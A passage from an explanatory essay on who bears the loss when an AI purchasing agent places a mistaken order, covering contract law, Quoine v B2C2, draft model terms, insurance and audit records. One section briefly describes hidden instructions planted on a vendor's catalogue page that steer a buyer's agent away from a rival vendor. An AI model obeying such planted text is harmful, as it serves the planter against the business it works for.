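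If the pump maker's software reuses the main supplier's country of origin for the backup's chips, the customs declaration will be wrong. If the company therefore missed a 25% tariff on a $72,000 order (both figures are illustrative), it would underpay by $18,000. The maximum penalty for negligence would generally be twice the missing duty, or $36,000, in addition to the duty. If the company disclosed the mistake before it knew of an investigation, the penalty would normally be only the interest on the missing duty.

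Under the customs statute, a clerical error is not a violation unless it is part of a pattern of negligence, and an electronic system's unintentional repetition of one clerical error does not count as such a pattern. A mistyped code that software copied into forty declarations might therefore go unpunished. The pump maker would have a weaker excuse if it had set up a rule for switching suppliers without considering that the country of origin might change.

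Officials can also stop goods without finding the importer at fault. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, they presume that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour, and the importer needs clear and convincing evidence to get them admitted. An agent might find cheap chips within minutes, but the factory could wait weeks for them while the company traced their origin.

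### The firm that cannot look inside

A small company may reasonably object that it cannot inspect the system it has to answer for. The pump maker can read its own contingency rule, but it cannot examine how the language model was trained, and an update might change how the agent reads suppliers' emails. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that users may lack information about a system's design and operation, particularly when another company runs it, and may not understand the information they do receive. The drafters considered requiring a system's operator to ensure that the system complied with the law, but chose rules for the contracting parties instead, partly because the operator may not be one of them.

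One reply is that a company can limit a system without understanding it. The pump maker didn't need to study a neural network to require two records of a delay, compare warranties or add an expiry date. Its mistakes were in the rule it had written. The backup supplier may also be a small company, and it knew even less about the agent.

The law makes some allowance for what a company could do. Negligence depends on what was reasonable, and the Treasury considers a company's size and sophistication when it sets a sanctions penalty. Contract law makes much less allowance, so the pump maker would owe the supplier for the chips even if it had configured everything carefully and the mistake came entirely from a defect in the agent.

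The objection is therefore strongest when the fault was in the system itself and the company could not have prevented it by changing any setting. The more a system can do without human input, the more likely an English court is to hold its developer liable for harm it causes while operating autonomously, according to Pinsent Masons' account of the taskforce's statement. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. A small firm whose purchasing agent runs on such a model may have a better claim against the company that built and sold the agent than against the company that trained the model.

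The Model Law leaves claims of this kind open. The pump maker would pay its supplier first and then try to recover the money from the system maker. This protects the supplier, but it helps the pump maker only if its contract with the system maker allows a worthwhile claim.

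## The view that system makers and trading partners should share the loss

If the pump maker must pay for everything its agent orders, the supplier and the system maker have less reason to be careful. A supplier that receives an absurd order can ship the goods and send an invoice, even if one phone call would have exposed the mistake. The system maker can leave a known fault unrepaired while its customers pay for the results. Some lawyers and lawmakers would therefore make these companies bear part of the loss in certain cases.

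Their argument is also about who could have prevented the harm. The backup supplier knew nothing about the pump maker's trigger, but a supplier may well know that a new customer has just ordered more than a year's supply. The system maker may know that its agent misreads a certain kind of email, because other customers have complained. Suppose this fault costs each of 500 customers $2,000 a year and would cost $100,000 to fix. Fixing it would save them $1 million a year in total, but no single customer would find the repair worth paying for.

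Sometimes the trading partner causes the mistake. In Darapaneni and colleagues' example, the hidden instruction was on the vendor's catalogue page, and the vendor profited from it. They point out that India's data protection law would not help the buyer, because the incident involved no personal data.

### When a seller may not rely on an order

Under the Model Law, an agent's order normally counts as the order of the business using it. The optional Article 8 makes an exception. Unless the two sides have agreed otherwise, the seller may not rely on the agent's action if both of these conditions hold:

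- The business using the agent could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the business did not expect it.

According to UNCITRAL's guide, a court should judge the first condition by what the business could reasonably have expected when the agent acted, given the type of transaction and the two sides' past practice. Showing that the business's staff were surprised is not enough. One view during the drafting was that an action is unexpected if the business would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms had it known. The second condition is met if a reasonable seller would have realised that the business did not expect the action.

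The false-alarm order probably fails both tests. It was within the limits the pump maker had set, and a company that relies on delivery records should expect some of them to be wrong. The backup supplier saw nothing unusual. The accidental order for 60,000 chips (an illustrative figure) is much more likely to pass, provided the supplier knew that the factory used only 1,000 a week.

The catalogue case falls in between. A vendor that planted the text would know that the buyer did not expect its agent to ignore a rival vendor, but if a hacker planted it, the vendor might know nothing about it. The buyer could also struggle to meet the first condition, because hidden instructions are a well-known way to attack agents.

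UNCITRAL made Article 8 optional because its drafters thought that existing law could deal with unexpected actions and that a separate rule might interfere with national contract law. Kern warns that countries may therefore adopt it unevenly. Kern suggests that companies can act before legislation passes by adding a sentence to their supply agreements to apply the Model Law to any automated contracting under them, or by copying in the relevant articles, including Article 8.

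### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

It is hard to decide what a seller knew when the seller was also a computer program. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. Quoine's software placed most of the orders that kept the market active, using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to this software. The software could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders in the market where customers traded the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin.

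By 19 April few orders were left. The exchange's system calculated from these that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Another trader, B2C2, used software that normally based its prices on other orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few orders to use. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2's software sold ether worth about 12 bitcoin for about 3,093 bitcoin.

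Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, citing the exchange's terms, which described completed orders as irreversible. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two customers had bought by mistake.

B2C2 won by four judges to one. Both sides' programs had run as programmed, and the majority held that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract.

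The majority added that, even if this had been the right kind of mistake, B2C2 had not known about it. Its software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so the majority looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether Boonen meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running. Anything a programmer learns later, up to the moment of the contract, also counts, so a trader who discovers an error and lets the program run to profit from it is not protected.

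The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance concluded that B2C2 had recognised the error at once and should not keep the windfall. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". Reversing the trades would have deprived B2C2 only of the windfall, and nobody else had yet acquired the bitcoin.

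Suppose the backup supplier's software accepts the accidental order for 60,000 chips at two in the morning. The majority would ask what the supplier's programmer was thinking when writing the code that accepts orders. The programmer probably never thought about mistaken orders, so the contract would stand. Mance would ask whether a sales manager who saw the order would have recognised an error. A manager who knew the factory's weekly use would at least suspect one. The error would be less obvious than in a sale at 250 times the market price, because some very large orders are genuine and hardly anyone knowingly pays that much. Neither approach would release the pump maker from the order for 6,000.

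The majority's approach makes automated contracts more predictable, but it also rewards a seller for keeping people away from incoming orders. The seller may lose the contract if a sales manager spots an obvious mistake and accepts the order anyway, but keeps it if a program accepts the order without detecting the mistake. Mance's approach seems fairer when the goods are still on the shelf, but it is harder to apply once the supplier has cut special parts or turned away another customer.

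Article 8 does not settle this disagreement. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for determining what a company knows when its software acts alone, but left the question to judges. Language models make that question harder to answer, because nobody programs their response to a particular order. The majority relied on the software being deterministic, so courts may need a different test for agents.

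Quoine had tried to protect itself with a statement on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that the statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it.

### Agreeing beforehand what counts as a mistake

Trading partners can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on terms before their agents start dealing. The European Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars that drafts proposals for European law, is preparing a set of such terms with UNCITRAL. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), dated 28 May 2026, appears to be the latest public draft. The institute's governing bodies have not approved it.

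The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* gives March 2027 as the project's end date, so the wording could still change. The European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* announces separate EU model terms, on which an expert group began work in July 2026.

The draft's first term requires each side to set its system's limits to match those in the contract, and to guarantee that it has done so. If the pump maker's contract with the backup supplier capped automated orders at $75,000 and someone entered $750,000 as the system's limit, the pump maker would be in breach (illustrative figures). The supplier would also know the cap, so it would have reason to query a larger order.

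The two sides then choose one of the draft's three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The table shows how each applies to the pump maker's two orders.

| An action is unexpected if it | False-alarm order for 6,000 chips (illustrative) | Order for 60,000 chips after the limit check fails (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | No, unless the contract allows such orders only for real delays | Yes, if the contract states the limit |
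| Was not one the parties could reasonably expect | Probably not | Probably |
| Departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set in line with the contract | No, unless "objectives" covers only real delays | Yes |

The false-alarm order was within every numerical limit, so the pump maker has to rely on what the purchase was for. The contract's wording, chosen months earlier, could therefore decide who is left with $72,000 of unwanted chips. The order was expected if the contract lets the agent buy "when its records show a delay", but it falls outside the permitted purpose if the agent may buy only "to replace chips that are late", because no chips were late.

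The pump maker has a weaker argument under the definition based on reasonable expectations. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner mention corrupted data as a possible source of unexpected actions, and a duplicated record might count as corrupted data. But a company that lets a single record trigger the release of an order should expect an occasional false alarm.

The draft also gives four options for what happens next. Suppose the contract uses the wording that favours the pump maker, and the planner learns at 08:30 that there was no delay.

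- Under option A, the order does not bind the pump maker, whether or not it tells the supplier.
- Option B does without an agreed definition. The pump maker must object promptly that it could not reasonably have expected the order. Both sides then review it, and the pump maker escapes only if the supplier agrees.
- Under option C, the order does not bind the pump maker, which must promptly say so. It can also choose to keep the chips if it promptly tells the supplier.
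- Option D also releases the pump maker if it gives prompt notice, but if it doesn't, the order stands.

Option A is hard on the supplier, which might pack and ship chips without knowing that nobody has to pay for them. Option C lets the pump maker keep the chips if their price has risen overnight and reject them if it has fallen. The need for prompt notice limits that advantage, but the draft does not define "prompt", and option C does not specify what happens if the notice is late. Option D seems the most workable for physical goods, because the supplier can treat silence as acceptance.

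A rejection that morning would also have prevented the $400,000 recall (an illustrative figure), because the chips would never have reached the production line. Once the factory had built the chips into pumps, the company could hardly claim to have rejected them. The terms therefore help a buyer most when somebody checks the agent's orders soon after it places them.

None of the options depends on whether the supplier could have seen the mistake, so the draft goes further than Article 8 and can place the loss on a supplier that did nothing wrong. A supplier may accept that in return for the same protection when its own software makes an error, or it may charge more. Kern warns that less experienced companies may have trouble negotiating such clauses. The pump maker would also have to sign the terms with its backup supplier before it needed any chips.

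### Arguing over 12%

Without such terms, disputes like Zhang's over the price spike can arise. In that case, the buyer and the supplier could not agree whether the system had authority to pay 12% more than the expected cost.

If the contract had used the definition based on the user's settings, the order would have stood, because the system stayed within its tolerance. If it had used the definition based on the contract, the two sides would only have had to check whether the contract stated a maximum price. Article 8 would probably not have helped the buyer either, because a supplier that charges an index-linked price during a spike has little reason to think the order is a mistake.

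The supplier therefore has the better case but may still not be paid. If the expected cost was $72,000, the two sides are disputing $8,640 (illustrative figures), and a lawsuit could easily cost more than that. The buyer can withhold the money while it investigates, although the supplier had no part in setting the tolerance.

### What the system maker's contract leaves unpaid

When the fault is in the agent itself, the pump maker's claim against the system maker starts with their contract. According to Foley & Lardner, standard AI contracts cap the seller's liability at the fees paid, often one year's subscription. They also exclude consequential damages, meaning indirect losses from a failure, such as lost production.

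Suppose the agent had misread "two days" in the main supplier's email as "twenty days", and there had been no duplicated record. The pump maker pays a licence fee of $100,000, so the cap would leave it to bear at least $300,000 of the $400,000 recall cost. If the exclusion also covers recall costs, the system maker would owe nothing for the recall, and the pump maker might recover only the $12,000 it overpaid for the chips. All figures are illustrative.

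System makers have a serious reason for these caps, because one bad update can affect every customer at once. If 500 customers each lost $400,000, their claims would total $200 million, four times the $50 million they pay in annual fees. Isolated errors are much cheaper to cover. If one customer in 200 had such a loss each year, raising the cap from $100,000 to $400,000 would cost the system maker an average of $1,500 per customer (these figures are also illustrative). Many buyers would pay that. A system maker could therefore offer a higher cap for isolated errors and keep a lower one for failures that affect many customers at once.

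Foley & Lardner advises buyers to negotiate higher caps, exceptions to the exclusion, insurance, and a promise that the seller will cover claims by outsiders. The pump maker would need both a higher cap and an exception. A cap of five times the fee would be enough for the recall, but only if the exclusion no longer ruled out recall costs. The firm also wants contracts to specify who checks the data and who pays if the override is unavailable when someone needs it.

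*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that market pressure already gives system makers a reason to prevent mistaken purchases, because sellers and websites can refuse to deal with an agent that causes too many returns or reversed card payments. This is plausible for online shopping, where a mistaken purchase often comes back to the seller. The pump maker's backup supplier had no reason to complain, since it had sold 6,000 chips at $2 above the main supplier's price.

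### What European product law covers

New EU rules on defective products apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage but, as in English law, does not have to show that anyone was careless.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. A developer that can still send updates keeps the product under its control, which makes it harder to argue that a fault arose only after the sale.

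The directive sets no cap on the system maker's liability, but only natural persons can claim compensation under it. The pump maker is a company, so it could not use the directive to recover the cost of the unwanted chips or the recall. The directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes, so the shopkeeper next door could not use it to recover the value of the ruined stock. Purely economic loss, such as an overpriced order or a stopped production line, does not by itself make anyone liable under the directive.

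A homeowner could claim for a ruined carpet, and a self-employed plumber could claim for a damaged van that is also the family car. But the obvious companies to claim against are the makers of the pump and the chip, because the agent only placed an order. The directive could matter more to system makers if an agent's fault leads to an injury, for example if the agent sends medicine along an overheated route and a patient takes the spoiled doses.

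The directive leaves contract claims alone, so business customers are back with whatever cap they signed.

The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the provider's fault caused the harm. The European Commission concluded that governments were unlikely to agree on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025. The proposal concerned claims outside contracts, so it would not have lifted the cap in the pump maker's licence.

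The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027, when the current term ends.

### The system makers' reply

System makers answer that they do not control how customers use their agents. A customer connects its own data, picks its suppliers, sets the agent's limits and decides who oversees it. Foley & Lardner, which advises manufacturers on buying these systems, partly agrees. It says that many failures start in the data feeding the model, and that a bad decision may also come from how the customer configured the system or from a lack of oversight.

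The pump maker's original loss supports the reply, because it came from a false record and a gap in the company's own rule. A system maker that sells the same agent to hospitals, supermarkets and pump factories cannot know that a shorter warranty on one chip matters so much to one customer. If it had to pay for such losses anyway, it would raise prices for everyone, including customers who write careful rules. The pump maker would also have less reason to correct its rule.

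But the reply is weaker when the system maker could have foreseen the customer's mistake. Duplicated records are common, and a company selling purchasing software should expect them. It could have the agent ignore duplicates by default, or warn a customer whose rule lets one record release $72,000. The system maker can make either change to the product once for all its customers.

The reply fails completely in the case of the misread email. The pump maker supplied accurate data and set a sensible trigger, but the agent misread two days as twenty. No limit the pump maker could reasonably have set would have corrected that reading, though a second check might have caught it. The system maker is best placed to test how its agent reads dates. Under a standard contract, it would still pay at most the $100,000 fee (an illustrative figure), and only if the pump maker first proved that the misreading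 caused the loss.

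## Does responsibility reach those who could have prevented the loss?

Supporters of both views on liability say their view would prevent the next loss. One side expects the pump maker to write better rules if it has to pay, and the other expects the system maker to repair its agent if it has to pay. But liability prevents losses only if it falls on people who could have foreseen the harm and had the power to stop it. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether such people always exist.

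### An elevator that nobody controlled

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that when a learning machine causes harm, it may not be fair to blame anyone. People are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice. With an ordinary product, the instructions usually determine who had control. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

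A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since the sale. Human supervision often can't solve the problem, because people use such machines for work that is too fast or too complicated for a person to check.

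The pump maker's false-alarm order leaves no gap of this kind, because the software followed a written rule exactly. The misread email comes closer to leaving one. Most language models don't keep learning from each customer as the elevator does, but their makers cannot find out how a model will interpret "two days" by looking inside it, so they have to test it and infer the rest.

Matthias also dismisses error statistics as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", because they cannot guarantee that a particular machine will work. That seems hasty. Suppose, for illustration, that one delivery record in 10,000 falsely reports a long delay, and the pump maker receives 5,000 records a year. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 39%. Anyone who asked for the error rate would have known to expect one eventually, even though nobody could have predicted which night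 it would happen. A manager who lets one such record release $72,000 is taking a gamble and can fairly be held responsible for it.

### Tracing the order back to a person

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, reply that people can be responsible without being in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is still responsible for choosing to drink and drive. A pilot who finds that the cockpit's automation prevents a safe manoeuvre may be to blame for not checking it before the flight. If engineers or inspectors did their jobs badly and the pilot reasonably relied on them, they may be responsible instead.

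Their account, developed mainly for autonomous weapons, sets two conditions for human control. One, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the facts and reasons that matter to people. They give an example of software that failed to do this: it seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background. The pump maker's rule had a similar defect. The company cared about late chips, but its trigger responded to a delivery record, which was wrong that night.

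The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system both to understand what it can do and to realise that others may rightly blame them for its effects. This condition can go unmet when different people each meet only half of it. For example, the system maker's engineers may know that the agent sometimes misreads dates in emails but think that its use is the customer's responsibility, while the customer's head of purchasing accepts responsibility for the agent's orders but believes that it reads emails perfectly.

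Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest ways to close responsibility gaps, though they don't show that gaps never occur. One is to train the people who will answer for a system. Another is to change its surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lanes if they cannot cope with cyclists. The pump maker could ask suppliers to enter delivery dates in a fixed field, so that the agent would not have to interpret a sentence.

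### What a signature settles

Because a named person approved the rule, pre-authorisation closes the responsibility gap for harm that this person could have foreseen. Duplicated records and different warranties are ordinary problems in purchasing, and a careful approver would have asked about both.

Suppose a manager signs the rule in January after testing the agent thoroughly, and in June an update makes the agent misread a date format it used to handle. If nobody told the manager about the update, the company can name the manager in its incident report, but the manager could not have prevented the mistake. The company would do better to ask who decided to install the update without a new test.

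### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, someone who had little control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed it mainly on human error. The operators had shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, but the control room gave them misleading information about the cooling water, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters that clogged that night. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault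 and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later found that Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was off.

The pump maker's planner could easily end up in the same position. Under the company's policy, planners supervise the agent by exception, so a manager could write after the recall that the planner "failed to cancel the order". That would be true but unfair, because nobody had sent the planner an alert and the free cancellation period ended before the planner's working day began.

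After the call to the main supplier later that morning, the planner knew that the factory did not need the chips and that they were coming from a supplier it had never used. A planner with the power to hold deliveries could have asked the quality department to test the chips before anyone built them into pumps. It would be reasonable to ask why that didn't happen, but not why the planner let the order go out.

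Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. A company that wants to be fair to its planner should therefore finish its investigation before it names anyone.

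### Who could have prevented what

Different people were in the best position to prevent the unnecessary order and the recall.

| Party | What it could have done | The $72,000 order (illustrative) | The $400,000 recall (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Remove duplicate records | Prevented | Prevented this time, but not after a real delay |
| System maker | Make the agent ignore duplicates by default | Prevented | Prevented this time, but not after a real delay |
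| Person who set the $75,000 limit | Set it below $72,000 | Prevented if the reviewer phoned the main supplier | Prevented after a real delay only if the reviewer noticed the warranty or asked for tests |
| Planner | Ask for tests before the factory used the chips | Not prevented | Prevented if the tests found the defect |
| Board | Pay for on-call staff, and require a second approver and an expiry date for each rule | Probably prevented | Probably prevented if the second approver came from the quality department |

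The data provider and the system maker could have prevented the false alarm most cheaply, but the pump maker and the supplier of the faulty chips were better placed to prevent the recall. Making the business pay is therefore a sensible way to assign most of this loss. It works much less well for the misread email, which the system maker was best placed to prevent.

The data provider may not know that one of its records can trigger a payment. Foley & Lardner suggests that contracts state what happens when data quality falls below an agreed level. Such a term would give the provider a reason to find out.

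Even when the right company pays, the person who could have prevented the loss may not notice it. The $400,000 comes out of the pump maker's profits, and the manager who set the limit may lose nothing. If the board responds by reprimanding the planner, the same rule could release another order the next morning. The loss helps prevent another only if the board traces it to the rule and gives somebody the time and authority to change the rule.

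### What a record has to contain

After a bad order, a company has to work out whether the cause was the model, the data, the settings or a lack of oversight. It needs records from the moment of the order, because the supplier list, the rule and the model may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose a minimum set of evidence for any action with outside consequences. The table applies the set's seven parts to the pump maker's order.

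| What to record | On the pump maker's night (illustrative) | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and with what authority | The purchasing agent, which could place orders up to $75,000 alone | Whether the agent was allowed to order |
| The rule, its version and the result | Late-delivery rule, version 3, "allow" | Whose wording released the order |
| The data at that moment | The delay record, its source and the approved-supplier list | Whether the data were wrong |
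| The exact action | 6,000 chips at $12 from the backup supplier | Whether the order obeyed the rule |
| Any approval, override or exception | None | Whether a person had a chance to stop it |
| A reference in the outside world | The purchase-order number | Which contract resulted |
| A link to the full log | A number that leads to the agent's earlier steps | How the agent reached its decision |

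Koch and Wellbrock suggest storing a hash of the data, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. The company also has to keep a copy of the data, because a hash can show that a saved copy is genuine but cannot recreate a lost one.

They also describe a purchasing agent that waits for approval and then records only an approval token, a code that lets the order proceed. The log does not show who gave the approval or what information that person had, so nobody can prove the purchase was sensible, even if it was.

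Suppose the pump maker's log contained the entry "approved, 02:03". The planner might have approved the order from home, a colleague might have used the planner's password, or the software might have treated two minutes without a reply as approval. Even if the planner tapped "approve", the screen might have shown only "Backup chips needed", with no mention of the price, the warranty or the single record behind the request. An entry like this could be worse for the planner than no entry. To be fair evidence, it would need to identify the person through a secure personal login and include the exact order and a copy of what was on the screen, though even then it couldn't prove that the person had read what was shown.

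A decision not to act is harder to record, because there is no order to attach the evidence to. The company should also log each alert, when someone opened it, and whether they dismissed it. It should save the information people could have checked at the time, such as the main supplier's shipping status. Without that information, it will have trouble showing that a phone call would have exposed the mistake.

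The system's maker will hold some of the evidence. Foley & Lardner advises customers to seek a contract that gives them access to decision logs and the seller's help in an audit. Even complete records may not explain why a language model misread an email, since the model can answer differently when someone repeats the test. Koch and Wellbrock predict that fuller records will make disputes cheaper to resolve, but they built their proposal from 24 existing sources and have not tested it.

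### Which losses insurers cover

Matthias mentions insurance as one way for society to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so insurers could end up covering AI losses they had never priced. This is changing unevenly.

In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which mainly cover injury to other people and damage to their property. According to Verisk's descriptions in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest excludes injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI, and another does the same for harm caused by a company's finished products. The definition of generative AI covers learning systems that are trained on data and can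 create content or responses, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

Under this wording, the pump maker's cover for the flood in the shop next door could, oddly, depend on what kind of software bought the faulty chip. The exclusion would not apply if a plain reorder program had bought it, but if a language-model agent had, the insurer could argue that the flood arose out of generative AI, even though the agent had nothing to do with the defect. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that there was not yet a leading case on how courts would read these exclusions.

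The pump maker's own losses are harder to insure. General liability cover usually doesn't pay for unwanted stock or for recalling a company's own products. Cyber policies usually require a security incident, and the false record did not come from a hacker. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that some insurers may not treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a cyber event. The insurer Chubb warns in its guide that policy wordings vary considerably. It tells buyers to check whether an AI error counts as a professional service and how the policy treats a failure by an outside vendor.

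Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI mistakes. Munich Re's *Insure AI* advertises a policy for losses from AI errors, including lost revenue and business interruption. The policy seems to fit the misread email better than the false record, where the data were wrong and the software followed its rule. Munich Re's *Client Seminars* describes explicit cover for AI risks as "still sparse".

It is unclear how many insurers use the new exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusions, did not know in July. AIG told the Illinois insurance regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its own, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Claims Journal found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording instead of excluding AI. Berkley's much broader exclusion is for policies that protect directors and professionals, among others. If the pump maker's shareholders sued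 the board for failing to oversee the agent, a policy with that exclusion might not cover the directors.

### Does insurance make companies more careful?

Insurance can weaken a company's reasons to be careful. Suppose a second approver costs the pump maker $3,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $400,000 recall from 2% to 1%. Without insurance, the approver saves the company $4,000 a year on average and is worth paying for. If the company has recall insurance and pays only the first $50,000 of a loss, the approver saves it just $500. The insurer saves the other $3,500, so it could offer a discount of, say, $3,000 to companies that use a second approver, and both sides would gain.

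An exclusion should have the opposite effect, since the company bears the whole loss again. But it can make a company more careful only if the company knows about it. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells data to insurers, says that many firms have lost cover for AI without realising it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Those firms face a larger loss and are no more careful than before.

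In a survey by the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance think tank, more than 90% of businesses said they needed insurance for AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Demand was higher among firms that had already had serious AI failures. If the riskiest firms are the most eager to buy, premiums will rise and careful firms may decide not to buy.

Insurers could limit this problem by charging careful firms less. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes policy renewals that are turning into audits of how companies govern AI. Nobody seems to have measured whether these audits, or the exclusions, lead to fewer bad orders. Insurers have few past claims on which to base a fair discount, and Li, an actuary, adds in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents leave thin audit trails. Before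 giving a discount for a second approver, the pump maker's insurer would want evidence that this person reads the rules, and a log containing only the word "approved" would not provide it.
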